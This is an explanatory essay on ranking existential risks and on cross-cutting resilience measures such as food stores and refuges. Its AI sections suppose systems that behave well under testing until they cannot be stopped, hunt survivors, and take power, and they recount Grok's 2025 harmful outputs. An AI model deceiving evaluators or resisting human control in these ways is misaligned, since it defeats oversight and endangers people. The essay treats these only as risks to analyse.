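# Ranking existential risks: which to address first, and which protections work against several

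## The risks, the ways of ranking them, and what resilience means

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The most discussed hazards are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers disagree about which deserves the most effort. Some also doubt that focusing on one hazard is best, since a measure such as a food reserve could save lives in several different disasters.

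People have worried about existential risks since the first nuclear weapons, but the field that studies them is young and small. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, a survey of the academic literature by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, traces the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It counts about ten documents on the subject in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023.

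### Existential risk, global catastrophe, hazard and risk factor

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) judges the seriousness of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects, including future people), its severity and its probability. An existential risk is extreme in both scope and severity. It would kill people or permanently ruin their prospects, and would affect all or nearly all future generations. A global catastrophe does severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers.

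US legislation limits "existential risk" to outcomes that would end in human extinction, according to the Washington think tank AEI. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds this definition too narrow because some outcomes would be similarly bad but leave people alive, such as an oppressive world government that never loses power. One drawback of the wider definition, she notes, is that someone living just after such a takeover could not know for certain that it was permanent.

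A comparison by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, helps show why a disaster can kill most people without being existential. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most readers to see the biggest gap between peace and the 99% war. He thought the gap between the two wars was bigger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion. With a world population of about eight billion, the 99% war would leave some 80 million survivors. If their descendants rebuilt civilisation, even after a thousand years, the war would have been the worst global catastrophe in history but not an existential one. Bostrom argues that anyone who calls a collapse permanent must explain why recovery would fail.

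A hazard is a direct source of harm, such as a war, a pathogen or an AI system acting against human interests. A risk factor is a condition that makes other catastrophes likelier or worse, even if it would not destroy humanity itself. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), give the example of regional wars, which can damage the international cooperation that many defences need. They compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion removed a safeguard, the use of separate routes for taxiing and take-off. A nuclear war could remove safeguards on a larger scale, so it can be both a hazard and a risk factor for later catastrophes.

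### How each hazard could lead to extinction or to a loss without recovery

**Nuclear war.** Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two ways nuclear war could lead to catastrophe. In the first, a government launches its missiles because a faulty warning system shows an incoming attack. Smoke from burning cities then dims the sun for years and crops fail around the world. This is called a nuclear winter, though climate modellers disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to cause one. In the second, a conventional war escalates into a nuclear one. Some people survive, but civilisation never recovers, and they are killed by a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have averted. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, even a "limited" exchange could bring down food, water and power systems far from any blast,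 because these systems are built more for efficiency than for resilience.

An **engineered pandemic** could start if a pathogen made more dangerous than those in nature escaped from a laboratory or a terrorist group released it. To kill everyone directly, the pathogen would have to be extraordinarily lethal, spread for a long time before anyone noticed, and reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and people in disaster shelters. One that fell short of this could still kill or frighten away enough workers to stop food and power supplies. Greaves counts such a pandemic as existential if the survivors remain at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns.

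**Climate change.** Researchers dispute whether warming could cause extinction. It might if the climate proved much more sensitive to greenhouse gases than they expect and continued burning of fossil fuels set off a catastrophic shift. Greaves describes a scenario in which extreme warming doesn't cause extinction but permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Climate change may matter more as a risk factor, since drought and famine could weaken governments and make wars harder to avoid.

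**AI.** An AI system could become far more capable than its developers foresaw and deliberately kill people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that, unlike a virus or a cold summer, a deliberate agent can anticipate survivors' plans and act against them. People could also misuse AI. A government could use advanced technology to make its rule permanent, or a terrorist could use AI to design a pathogen. Deaths from such a pathogen could be classified under either AI or pandemics.

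### What "first priority" can mean

A person who calls one of these hazards the first priority may mean that it is the most probable, that it could happen soonest, that extra effort would achieve the most there, or that people talk about it most. These criteria can produce different rankings. A nuclear war could start tomorrow and still be less probable, over a century, than a disaster from a technology that nobody has built yet. A very probable danger may also be one that nobody knows how to reduce.

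Rankings also depend on the unit of measurement. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports on a Lancet commission of 37 experts who compared 17 threats to health. Nuclear war and malicious use of AI ranked highest, on a list that also included tobacco and obesity. The commission could compare such different threats because it measured them all in disability-adjusted life years, the years of healthy life lost to illness and early death, from 2025 to 2100. On that measure Parfit's two wars are almost equal, since they kill nearly the same number of living people, whereas a ranking of existential risks would treat them as vastly different.

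Salience, the amount of attention a risk gets, is the weakest of the four guides, and it can differ greatly from the size of the risk. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on socially useful careers, gives the example of "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public donated over $700,000, while the far larger number of children dying of malaria every day drew little notice. It also argues that the problems everyone discusses are probably not the ones where a newcomer can do most good, because other people have already done the easiest work. That is a reasonable rule of thumb for charities, but a risk can fill the newspapers while very few people work to reduce it. People may also be talking about a risk because the evidence for it has become stronger.

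Jehn and colleagues find that AI gets the most papers in the literature on existential risk, with climate change a close second. Their count shows where researchers have put their attention, but we can't infer from it whether they chose well.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual way of judging where extra effort achieves most is a test of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project that looked for the best uses of charitable money, according to the EA Forum, the online forum of the effective altruism movement. Owen Cotton-Barratt later turned it into arithmetic:

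- Importance is the good done for each percentage of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that comes from one extra dollar or one extra worker.

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra dollar or worker. Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so a million dollars does more good in a field that has almost nothing than in one that has billions.

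The invented figures below show how a smaller risk can take priority over a larger one. They assume that small increases in spending have proportional effects, so a 1% increase achieves 1% of what doubling the spending would.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe this century | 10% | 2% |
| Present spending | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Share of the risk that doubled spending would remove | 5% | 5% |
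| Increase in spending from an extra $10 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share of the risk that the extra $10 million removes | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| Resulting fall in the chance of catastrophe | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Risk A is five times as probable as Risk B, but the extra $10 million does twenty times as much good against Risk B. This holds only for the next $10 million. The advantage of spending against Risk B shrinks as that spending grows, and on these figures it would be gone before the spending reached $2 billion.

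The result also depends heavily on the third row. If doubled spending removed only 0.25% of Risk B, the two would tie, and if it removed less than that, Risk A would come first. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* says tractability is typically the hardest factor to score, because it has to be forecast, while neglectedness can mostly be counted. It also says that a narrow problem tends to score higher than a broad one (malaria will look more pressing than "global health"), so a motivated person can improve a cause's score by redefining it. The guide has no general method for scoring a problem that will attract much more effort later than it does today, which matters for existential risks because some may be decades away.

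### Prevention, response and resilience

People can intervene against a catastrophe at three stages. Prevention stops it from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience means surviving and recovering if it does become global. These terms come from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. "Resilience" is narrower here than in everyday speech, where it might cover a hospital that copes well with a bad winter.

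Suppose a terrorist group wants to release an engineered virus. Prevention is everything done beforehand to keep the release from happening, such as combating the extremism that produces such groups or restricting access to the information they would need.

Suppose prevention fails and the virus begins to spread in one city. Health agencies now have to detect the outbreak and contain it quickly, because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in a month. If the virus has a long incubation period, that month passes before doctors know that anything is wrong. Health agencies therefore benefit from doing much of the work in advance, by keeping staff ready and writing plans that they can carry out at once.

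Now suppose that containment fails too, and the virus kills most people on every continent. Whether this global catastrophe becomes an existential one depends on resilience. Some people may escape infection on remote islands or in a refuge, a place stocked and isolated so that some people survive. To be resilient, they also need enough food to last the following years, and enough knowledge and equipment to rebuild.

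The boundaries between the stages are loose, and a measure can help at more than one. A measure that helps against more than one hazard is called cross-cutting. For example, a food store on an isolated island might help after a pandemic or a nuclear winter, though it would protect much less against an AI system that was looking for survivors.

### Where the views part

People who rank existential risks disagree partly about what should count as evidence. Hundreds of AI researchers have signed a statement that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A scientist at RAND, an American research institute, replied in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war are the more tangible concerns. Both have historical precedents, while an AI takeover has none. Bostrom answers this kind of doubt by arguing that being unable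 to measure a risk does not make it negligible. It remains unclear, though, how far anyone should trust a ranking that depends on measuring such a risk.

Time also makes risks harder to rank. The dangers change, and public attention may have shifted in response or for other reasons. People who agree on the size of two risks can still disagree about whether to address the nearer one first or to start now on the more distant one because that work will take decades.

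Those who favour measures that protect against several risks have to show that these measures work. The same reserves and refuges might help after a war, a pandemic and an attack by an AI system, or they might mostly protect against a loss of sunlight. It is also unclear whether better institutions can lower several risks at once, and whether anyone can build them on purpose. Even where resilience works, it competes for money with prevention, which would spare the billions of people who would not fit in a refuge.

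## Which risk should come first: AI, or nuclear war and pandemics

Some researchers put AI first because they expect systems that could outthink anyone trying to stop them. Others put nuclear war and engineered pandemics first because the warheads already exist, as does much of the science needed to engineer a pathogen. Both groups accept that AI could help someone make a pathogen, so part of their disagreement is about whether to count that danger as an AI risk or a pandemic risk. The rest is about how fast AI will improve and how much to trust an argument about something that has never happened.

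### The case for AI first

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* ranks the risks from advanced AI highest, with engineered pandemics below them and climate change lower still. Its two main examples of AI risks are that people could lose control of autonomous systems and that a dictator could use AI to concentrate power.

The argument begins with how general AI could become. A machine that could learn any task could also learn to do AI research and help build its successor. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people do research on the most advanced AI today. If AI systems could match a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of them. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford group Forethought, estimates that this would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one. Forethought thinks science as a whole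 could then make a century of progress in under ten years. At that speed, the discoveries of the 20th century, from penicillin to genetic engineering, would have arrived between 1900 and 1910, and governments would have had two or three elections to respond.

Systems that capable might be impossible to control. 80,000 Hours compares people's position to that of chimpanzees, which are stronger than humans but depend on humans for their survival. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' point about a deliberate agent also applies to AI. A hostile AI system could read a government's pandemic plan and look for its gaps, which a virus can't do. It could also behave well under testing and wait until nobody could stop it, in which case its developers would learn very little from good test results.

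An AI system might be hostile because its developers have no direct way to specify what it will aim at. They adjust a huge set of numbers repeatedly until the outputs look right, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, after engineers had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok spent 16 hours praising Hitler and describing sexual assaults on public figures. Nobody at xAI wanted this result, so the episode is good evidence that developers can't fully predict the effects of their instructions. It is much weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to take power, since Grok took its instructions too far and had no plan of its own.

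People may also get only one attempt at alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Engineers made flying safe by studying crashes, but they could not study an AI takeover afterwards and build a better system. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that he tries to forecast when AI systems will be able to take over the world, a moment he calls the "deadline for alignment".

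Nobody can learn from the final disaster with any existential risk, but some risks give people more chance to learn from smaller disasters first. Health agencies learn something about severe epidemics from ordinary ones, and developers could learn from AI systems that misbehave in minor ways. The argument that AI should come first because we get only one attempt is therefore most convincing if AI goes from harmless to uncontrollable quickly. Ord doubts that it will. He told Wiblin that AI systems improving other AI systems probably won't cause an explosion in capability, though he thinks the possibility is credible enough to prepare for. He also expects gradual progress to make the threat more visible. Someone who shares his view can still put AI first, but needs to explain why people wouldn't heed the warnings.

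The dictator scenario could happen with AI systems that obey orders. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If obedient AI systems did those jobs, a regime could lose its main internal weakness. If the regime then lasted forever, it would be an existential catastrophe under the wider definition. Solving the control problem would not remove this danger, because making AI systems more obedient would also make them more useful to a dictator.

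AI could also change every other risk on the list. 80,000 Hours expects successful development to make clean energy cheaper and produce new treatments for disease, which would help with climate change and pandemics. Failure could start a war. In one scenario, Russia sees that the United States is about to gain a permanent technological lead and threatens to attack before that happens. These effects are a good reason to care about AI, but other risks could also affect AI. A nuclear war in the next ten years could destroy the chip factories that AI depends on, or leave its development to a less careful government.

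80,000 Hours ranks risks by how neglected they are as well as by how large they are. It estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. Because the ranking depends partly on where one more worker would achieve most, a reader could accept it and still believe that nuclear war is more probable than an AI disaster.

### What the 2023 statement claims

In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that supports making AI risk a priority, but not necessarily the first one. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited AI researchers, and the chief executives of the three leading AI companies. According to 80,000 Hours, they declared that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, alongside other threats to whole societies, and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

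The signatories called AI a global priority, but they gave no probability and didn't claim that AI was more dangerous than pandemics or nuclear war, or that it deserved more money. Someone who thinks nuclear war is ten times likelier than AI to end humanity could still sign the statement. The statement shows that many people who know the technology take the risk of extinction seriously, which matters because critics have often treated the idea as science fiction. But it places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so ranking AI above them requires further arguments.

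### The case for nuclear war and pandemics first

A nuclear war could start today, with weapons that already exist. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission that compared 17 threats to health for the medical journal *The Lancet* wrote that the risk "is not hypothetical" and counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. That is about one close call every three years.

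*When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a statistical study, uses documented close calls to estimate how long a civilisation can survive while it keeps nuclear weapons on high alert. It puts the yearly risk of collapse at roughly 0.1% to 1%, which over a century would add up to about 10% at the lower figure and 63% at the higher. No close call has ever led to a nuclear war, so researchers can't measure how many close calls occur per war, and the estimate depends heavily on their assumptions. The study also finds that the risk seems to have fallen since the Cold War, though the period since then is too short to be sure. Both figures are for the collapse of a civilisation, which some people could survive.

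80,000 Hours ranks AI above pandemics, but its account contains much of the case for putting pandemics first. Major pandemics arise every few decades. COVID-19 probably killed more than 20 million people and did over $10 trillion of economic damage, and it was far less lethal than some known diseases. Biological engineering gets cheaper every year. In 2006, journalists at *The Guardian* ordered segments of smallpox DNA by post. 80,000 Hours thinks an engineered pandemic could kill over 90% of the world's people, and that some cults, would-be mass murderers or governments might want the means to cause one.

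The claim that the danger exists now is stronger for nuclear weapons than for pathogens. 80,000 Hours says that engineers will "eventually" be able to make diseases much worse than natural ones, so the worst pandemics, like AI takeover, still depend on future technology. But they need less new technology than AI takeover does. A disease as infectious as measles and as deadly as Ebola would be new, but both properties already exist in nature.

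People who favour this ordering also say they can explain how the disasters would happen. Researchers can study each step towards a nuclear winter separately. Physicists know what a warhead does to a city, and crop scientists can work out how much wheat grows in dimmer light. An AI takeover would require a system with the wrong goals to hide them, gain access to money or machinery, and defeat everyone who resists. Most of those steps have never happened on a large scale. This is why the RAND scientist who answered the 2023 statement called nuclear war and pandemics more tangible.

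But a danger that people understand better isn't necessarily larger. The final step, from mass death to extinction, is poorly understood for all these hazards, because nobody has seen a modern society try to recover after losing most of its people. Ranking nuclear war first therefore also relies on an argument about something without precedent, although the unprecedented part comes later in the chain of events than it does with AI.

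Understanding the steps does make it easier to find places to intervene. 80,000 Hours calls pandemics an unusually solvable problem. Laboratories could sequence the genetic material in waste water and raise the alarm when something grew exponentially, and governments could stockpile protective equipment for essential workers. Nuclear powers have also found ways to disarm without trusting each other. Ord told Wiblin that the United States and the Soviet Union sawed surplus bombers in half and pulled the pieces apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. By contrast, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, has admitted that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work." An extra million dollars might therefore achieve more against a pandemic even if AI were the larger risk. But it might achieve very little against nuclear war, because governments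 control the weapons and outsiders have limited influence.

Much of the danger from AI would arrive through weapons people already fear. An AI system that wanted to kill everyone would need some physical means, and the Lancet commissioners' examples of malicious AI use include biological weapons and autonomous nuclear weapons, as Common Dreams reports. Securing laboratories and warheads would remove two of those means and also protect people from human attackers. A supporter of the AI-first view would reply that an intelligent attacker looks for whatever routes remain open. The commissioners also describe an AI system gaining control of financial networks and key infrastructure. Neither side can show how many such routes there are. Closing two of them might only delay an attack if there are many, but it would greatly reduce the danger if pathogens and nuclear weapons are the only practical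 ways to kill billions of people.

### How the Lancet Commission sorted its threats

The Lancet Commission presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes a pyramid with threats that could cause human extinction by 2100 at the top. The middle level contains major catastrophic threats, each of which the commissioners expect to cause the loss of more than a billion years of healthy life by 2100. The base is the wider set of conditions that affect health.

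The Commission's 17 threats fill the upper two tiers. Only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI are in the top one. Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future* lists the fifteen in the second tier:

- climate change, air pollution, conventional war and naturally occurring pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, high blood pressure, obesity, poor mental health and unhealthy ageing
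- smoking and high alcohol consumption
- income inequality, low educational attainment and declining international aid

AI is a late addition to the Commission's work. When the Commission began in December 2022, IHME (2022) named pandemics, climate change and conflict among the threats to examine but did not mention AI. IHME is the health research institute whose director co-chairs the Commission.

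The commissioners count only the *amenable* part of the healthy years lost to each threat, meaning the part that policy could save. A threat's score is the difference in healthy years between a plausible best scenario and a plausible worst one from 2025 to 2100. Limiting warming to about 1.8°C instead of letting it reach 4.4°C, for example, would save some 1.89 billion healthy years, according to Asianet Newsable. A disaster that nobody could do anything about would score zero, however many people it killed, so the score is closer to importance multiplied by tractability than to importance alone.

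AI is in the pyramid's top tier because, unlike obesity, it could cause extinction, not because of this arithmetic. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* puts malicious AI at about 10.4 billion healthy years lost, roughly the same as natural pandemics and obesity, which are both lower in the pyramid.

An invented example shows how such different threats can get similar scores. Suppose a disaster would kill all eight billion people alive and cost each of them 40 healthy years, or 320 billion years in total. If it had a 3% chance of happening and good policy could eliminate that risk, its score would be 9.6 billion. Obesity could reach the same score by taking 1.2 years of healthy life from each of eight billion people. A health minister might consider the two equally urgent, but someone concerned with existential risk would give the disaster much higher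 priority because, like the worse of Parfit's two wars, it would leave no one to have descendants.

The Commission puts AI and nuclear war in the same tier, so it isn't good evidence that either should come first. An accompanying editorial in *The Lancet* says that the likelihood of both remains low, and that the aim was to prompt action, not to rank the threats. CNN also notes that the AI estimate is theoretical, since no malicious AI event has yet done harm on a global scale, and that the forecasters who worked with the Commission differed widely. The Commission does give some support to the more modest claim that health experts comparing very different dangers picked out the same two technologies that existential risk researchers worry about.

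### Climate change as a direct cause and as a risk factor

Neither ordering puts climate change near the top, although 80,000 Hours notes that young people in polls routinely call it the world's most pressing issue. The organisation expects climate change to do enormous harm through floods, famines, fires and droughts, but ranks it lower because the harm would probably stop well short of ending civilisation. The worst scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, involve about 6°C of warming, and even then most of the Earth would remain habitable.

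Two calculations, one of crop yields and one of income, support this. With 5°C of warming, maize yields near the equator would fall by about 24%, while wheat yields in temperate regions would most likely rise by about 18%. Overall crop yields have roughly tripled since 1961, so even a 30% loss could leave farmers growing more per hectare than they do today. If the world economy grows by 2.5% a year, people will be about six times richer in 75 years. If warming reduces that income by 30%, which is among the most pessimistic estimates of the damage, they will still be 4.2 times richer.

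Both calculations assume that farmers keep improving their crops and that the economy keeps growing. A major war could end both trends, and climate change might help cause such a war. Averages also hide the losses of the people hit hardest. Better harvests in Canada can feed a country near the equator only if trade continues and that country can afford the food.

People who want climate change higher on the list therefore tend to argue that it makes other disasters more likely. *Navigating the path forward*, an account of the 2025 Canadian Conference on Global Health, records participants calling climate change a "threat multiplier" that worsens hunger and water shortages, drives people from their homes and spreads infectious disease. Rutter, Wabnitz and Nambiar (2026), in *The Lancet Commission on improving population health post-COVID-19*, describe environmental damage, outbreaks of infectious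 disease and chronic illness as closely connected threats. These public health claims make it plausible that warming would weaken governments and strain relations between them, but we can't infer from them how much likelier a nuclear war would become.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of warming directly causing extinction this century is 1 in 10,000, and that all other hazards together carry a 2% chance of an existential catastrophe. If warming accounts for a tenth of that 2%, its indirect contribution is 1 in 500, twenty times its direct one. An estimate that considered only whether heat could kill everyone would miss nearly all of the danger from warming. But stopping the warming would still leave the other nine-tenths of the 2%. Climate change would come first because of its indirect effects only if it caused a large share of the wars or pandemics that could end humanity,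 and nobody has shown that it does.

The case for addressing climate change first would also have to account for how much more money it already receives. 80,000 Hours puts all climate finance at about $1.6 trillion a year, against probably less than $10 billion for reducing the chance of the worst pandemics, a difference of at least 160 times. The comparison exaggerates how well funded climate change is, because much of the money pays for power stations and other things people want anyway. Still, if warming matters mainly because it could lead to war, spending money directly on preventing war may do more for humanity's survival than spending the same amount on cutting emissions.

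### Whether an AI-made pathogen counts as AI or as a pandemic

If a terrorist used an AI system to design a virus that killed almost everyone, AI and biology would both be part of the cause. Anyone ranking hazards would have to decide which one to count the deaths under.

The risks from AI and pandemics already overlap in ordinary research. Scientists train AI models on biological data to predict how proteins and viruses behave, which saves them many laboratory experiments. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that a model that can design antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus better at infecting cells. A regulator might treat that model as a problem of AI safety or of biosecurity.

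Organisations group these risks differently. RAND (2024), assessing six catastrophic threats, puts all severe pandemics under one heading, whether natural or from synthetic biology. The Lancet Commission includes AI-designed biological weapons under malicious AI, and its separate entry for pandemics covers only "naturally occurring" ones, according to Business Today's *Humanity’s 2100 survival warning*. That list has no obvious place for a virus engineered without AI, while a nuclear war started by AI fits under two headings. Common Dreams reports autonomous nuclear weapons among the dangers of AI, and AI deployment of nuclear weapons among the ways a nuclear conflict could begin. The Commission's heading of "malicious use" also covers loss of control, where the AI system itself is the danger and nobody need have intended harm.

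The table below uses made-up probabilities to show how much these choices can matter. Each route leads to an existential catastrophe this century, and the routes don't overlap.

| Route | Chance in 1,000 | Heading if any role for AI decides | Heading if the weapon decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system kills or disempowers people by other means | 2 | AI | AI |
| Someone uses AI to make a pathogen | 4 | AI | Pandemics |
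| Someone makes a pathogen without AI | 3 | Pandemics | Pandemics |
| AI sets off a nuclear war | 2 | AI | Nuclear war |
| A nuclear war starts without AI | 1 | Nuclear war | Nuclear war |

If every catastrophe in which AI plays any role is counted as an AI risk, AI comes first with 8 chances in 1,000, followed by pandemics with 3 and nuclear war with 1. If catastrophes are counted by the weapon involved, pandemics come first with 7, followed by nuclear war with 3 and AI with 2. The total is 12 either way. Two people could therefore agree on every row of the table and still tell a government to address different risks first.

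Adding up separate estimates can also count the same risk twice. An AI specialist might report 8, a pandemic specialist 7 and a nuclear specialist 3, each counting every route that involves their subject. Their estimates add up to 18, but the true total is 12 because two of the routes are counted twice.

Someone who counts AI-made pathogens as an AI risk should also count the money that biosecurity programmes spend against them. Otherwise they include the whole danger but only part of the existing effort, and AI looks more neglected than it is. 80,000 Hours' figure of 1,000 people covers work on alignment and control, so it is a fair measure of neglect for loss of control, but not for every danger in which AI plays a part. Since the organisation calls loss of control perhaps the greatest AI risk, its ranking depends less on the choice of heading than the invented ranking does. A ranking that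 relied mostly on AI-made pathogens would be much easier to overturn by counting them under pandemics instead.

Counting only the risk that would disappear without AI can still produce shares that add up to more than the total. Perhaps one in four of the people who used AI to make a pathogen would have succeeded anyway, which would make AI responsible for 3 of the 4 chances on that route. But if the attack needed both the AI system and a supplier of DNA, removing either would have prevented it, so the same chances could be attributed to each.

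Comparing measures instead of hazards avoids the difficulty. On the invented figures, a programme of waste-water monitoring and protective equipment that halved the danger from every engineered pathogen would remove 3.5 chances in 1,000. Safeguards that halved the danger from AI-made pathogens alone would remove 2. A better way of controlling AI systems might remove 1 if it halved the danger from only the first route, or 4 if it halved the danger from every route involving AI. These results depend on how many routes a measure covers and how well it works on each, not on the heading under which each route is listed.

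## The case for measures that protect against several risks at once

A government that can't decide whether nuclear war or a pandemic is the greater danger could spend money on something that helps against both. A food stockpile, for example, might keep people alive after either disaster, though it wouldn't prevent one. To judge whether such a measure is worth the money, the government needs some idea of how much it would lower the chance of extinction.

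### The three-layer model

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat prevention, response and resilience as three layers of defence. A hazard causes extinction only if it gets past all of them, and each layer has its own probability of failing:

- *c* is the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins.
- *g* is the chance that response then fails and the catastrophe becomes global.
- *e* is the chance that resilience then fails and humanity dies out.

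The chance of extinction from that hazard, over a period such as the years to 2100, is *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

In an example with invented numbers for an engineered pandemic, there is a one in five chance that somebody releases the pathogen (*c* = 0.2). Half of such releases lead to a global catastrophe (*g* = 0.5), and one in ten of those catastrophes ends in extinction (*e* = 0.1). Multiplying the three gives *p* = 0.01, or a 1% chance of extinction.

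Halving any one factor halves *p* to 0.5%, but that requires lowering *g* by 0.25 and *e* by only 0.05. Equal absolute cuts have unequal effects, as the table shows for a cut of 0.05 in each factor.

| Factor | Before | After | New chance of extinction | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* (prevention fails) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75% | 0.25 |
| *g* (response fails) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90% | 0.10 |
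| *e* (resilience fails) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50% | 0.50 |

The cut does five times as much good when applied to *e* as when applied to *g*, because it removes half of *e* but only a tenth of *g*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise people to ask which factor they could halve the most times with the money they have.

On this measure, making a global catastrophe half as likely to kill everyone is worth as much as making it half as likely to start. That is true only if extinction is all that counts, because *p* leaves out deaths in catastrophes that some people survive.

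### When to spread a budget over all three layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large budget over all three layers because each layer has diminishing returns. After the easiest improvements to one layer, the next dollar does more good in another. They call this approach defence in depth, a term that comes from military strategy, according to the EA Forum's *Defense in depth*.

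For example, suppose the first halving costs $1 billion for prevention, $2 billion for response and $3 billion for resilience, and each further halving of the same factor costs twice as much as the one before. A government with $1 billion should spend it all on prevention. With $8 billion, it could halve *c* three times for $7 billion, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.125%. The remaining $1 billion wouldn't pay for a fourth halving. Halving *c* twice and *g* and *e* once each would cost exactly $8 billion and lower the risk to 0.0625%.

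The advice is much weaker for small budgets, which may not be enough to fund all the best opportunities in one layer. A charity with a few million dollars could accept the model and still spend all its money on prevention.

Spreading money over every layer is also a mistake when one factor is close to 1 and very hard to reduce. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, the damage would be global almost at once, so money spent on response would achieve very little. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on finding and deflecting asteroids, and on securing food production in case one hit.

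The calculation also leaves out how work on one layer can help or harm another. Travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a life-saving treatment. Better prevention could change which disasters still happen. If it stopped only the less skilled terrorists, the remaining attacks would be harder to contain, so *g* would rise as *c* fell.

A single event can also defeat several layers of protection, which is called a common-cause failure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn, for example, against storing the plan for a power cut on computers, because the power cut could make the plan inaccessible.

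### How a catastrophe could reach the last survivors

Whether a resilience measure works depends on how the hazard would finally cause extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this the endgame and divide it into five classes. Ubiquity, vector and agency risks kill everyone directly, while habitat and capability risks leave survivors who can't keep humanity going in the long run.

| Class | How it leads to extinction | Example | What might help |
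|---|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | The danger is everywhere that people could live | A deadly toxin spreads through the whole atmosphere | Settlements on other planets, in the distant future |
| Vector | People carry the danger with them | A lethal virus spreads for a long time before symptoms appear | Isolated communities that can support themselves |
| Agency | Someone or something deliberately tries to reach everyone | An AI system kills people to stop them from interfering | Refuges that keep working after society breaks down |
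| Habitat | The environment no longer supports human life | Dust or smoke blocks sunlight for years | Food production that can continue in the dark |
| Capability | Society loses an ability that it needs to survive | Civilisation collapses and a later disaster kills the survivors | Tools and knowledge for rebuilding |

Hazards with very different causes can do the same kind of damage. An asteroid strike and a nuclear war, for example, could both darken the sky and ruin harvests. Stored food could help in either case, whereas better missile warning systems could help prevent only the nuclear war. This is the main reason to expect resilience measures to protect against more risks than preventive measures, which usually have to address a specific cause.

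One hazard can also lead to more than one outcome. Food would help people live through a nuclear winter, but they would also need tools and skills to rebuild afterwards.

How likely survivors of a collapse are to rebuild is an open question, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that the answer affects where money should go. If a collapse would often be permanent, strengthening resilience is particularly important. If survivors would nearly always recover, even after enormous destruction, it makes more sense to focus on hazards that could kill them anyway.

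### From single hazards to risk factors

Protective measures differ in how many risks they cover. A system for deflecting asteroids protects only against asteroids. Other measures cover a whole class of hazards. Restricting access to dangerous information, for example, could prevent many kinds of terrorist attack, whether on people's health or the food supply. The broadest measures address risk factors, such as bad global governance, that weaken every layer of defence.

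Some risk factors develop slowly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that resilience may decline as countries specialise and depend more on each other, since a country that imports its food and medicine may struggle when trade stops. Others are sudden, such as a global catastrophe that leaves survivors too weak to withstand a second one.

Combinations like this may be among the more likely routes to extinction. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) judges that a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction directly but would severely damage people's ability to deal with other threats. ÓhÉigeartaigh also finds engineered pathogens more plausible as one of several causes than as the only one. Anything that helps survivors recover quickly from the first disaster therefore also gives them some protection against the second.

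A practical way to find measures that protect against several risks is to look for damage that different disasters have in common. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes each disaster by the critical systems it breaks, how the damage spreads around the world and the human failures that let it happen. A critical system, such as the food supply, is anything whose serious disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form.

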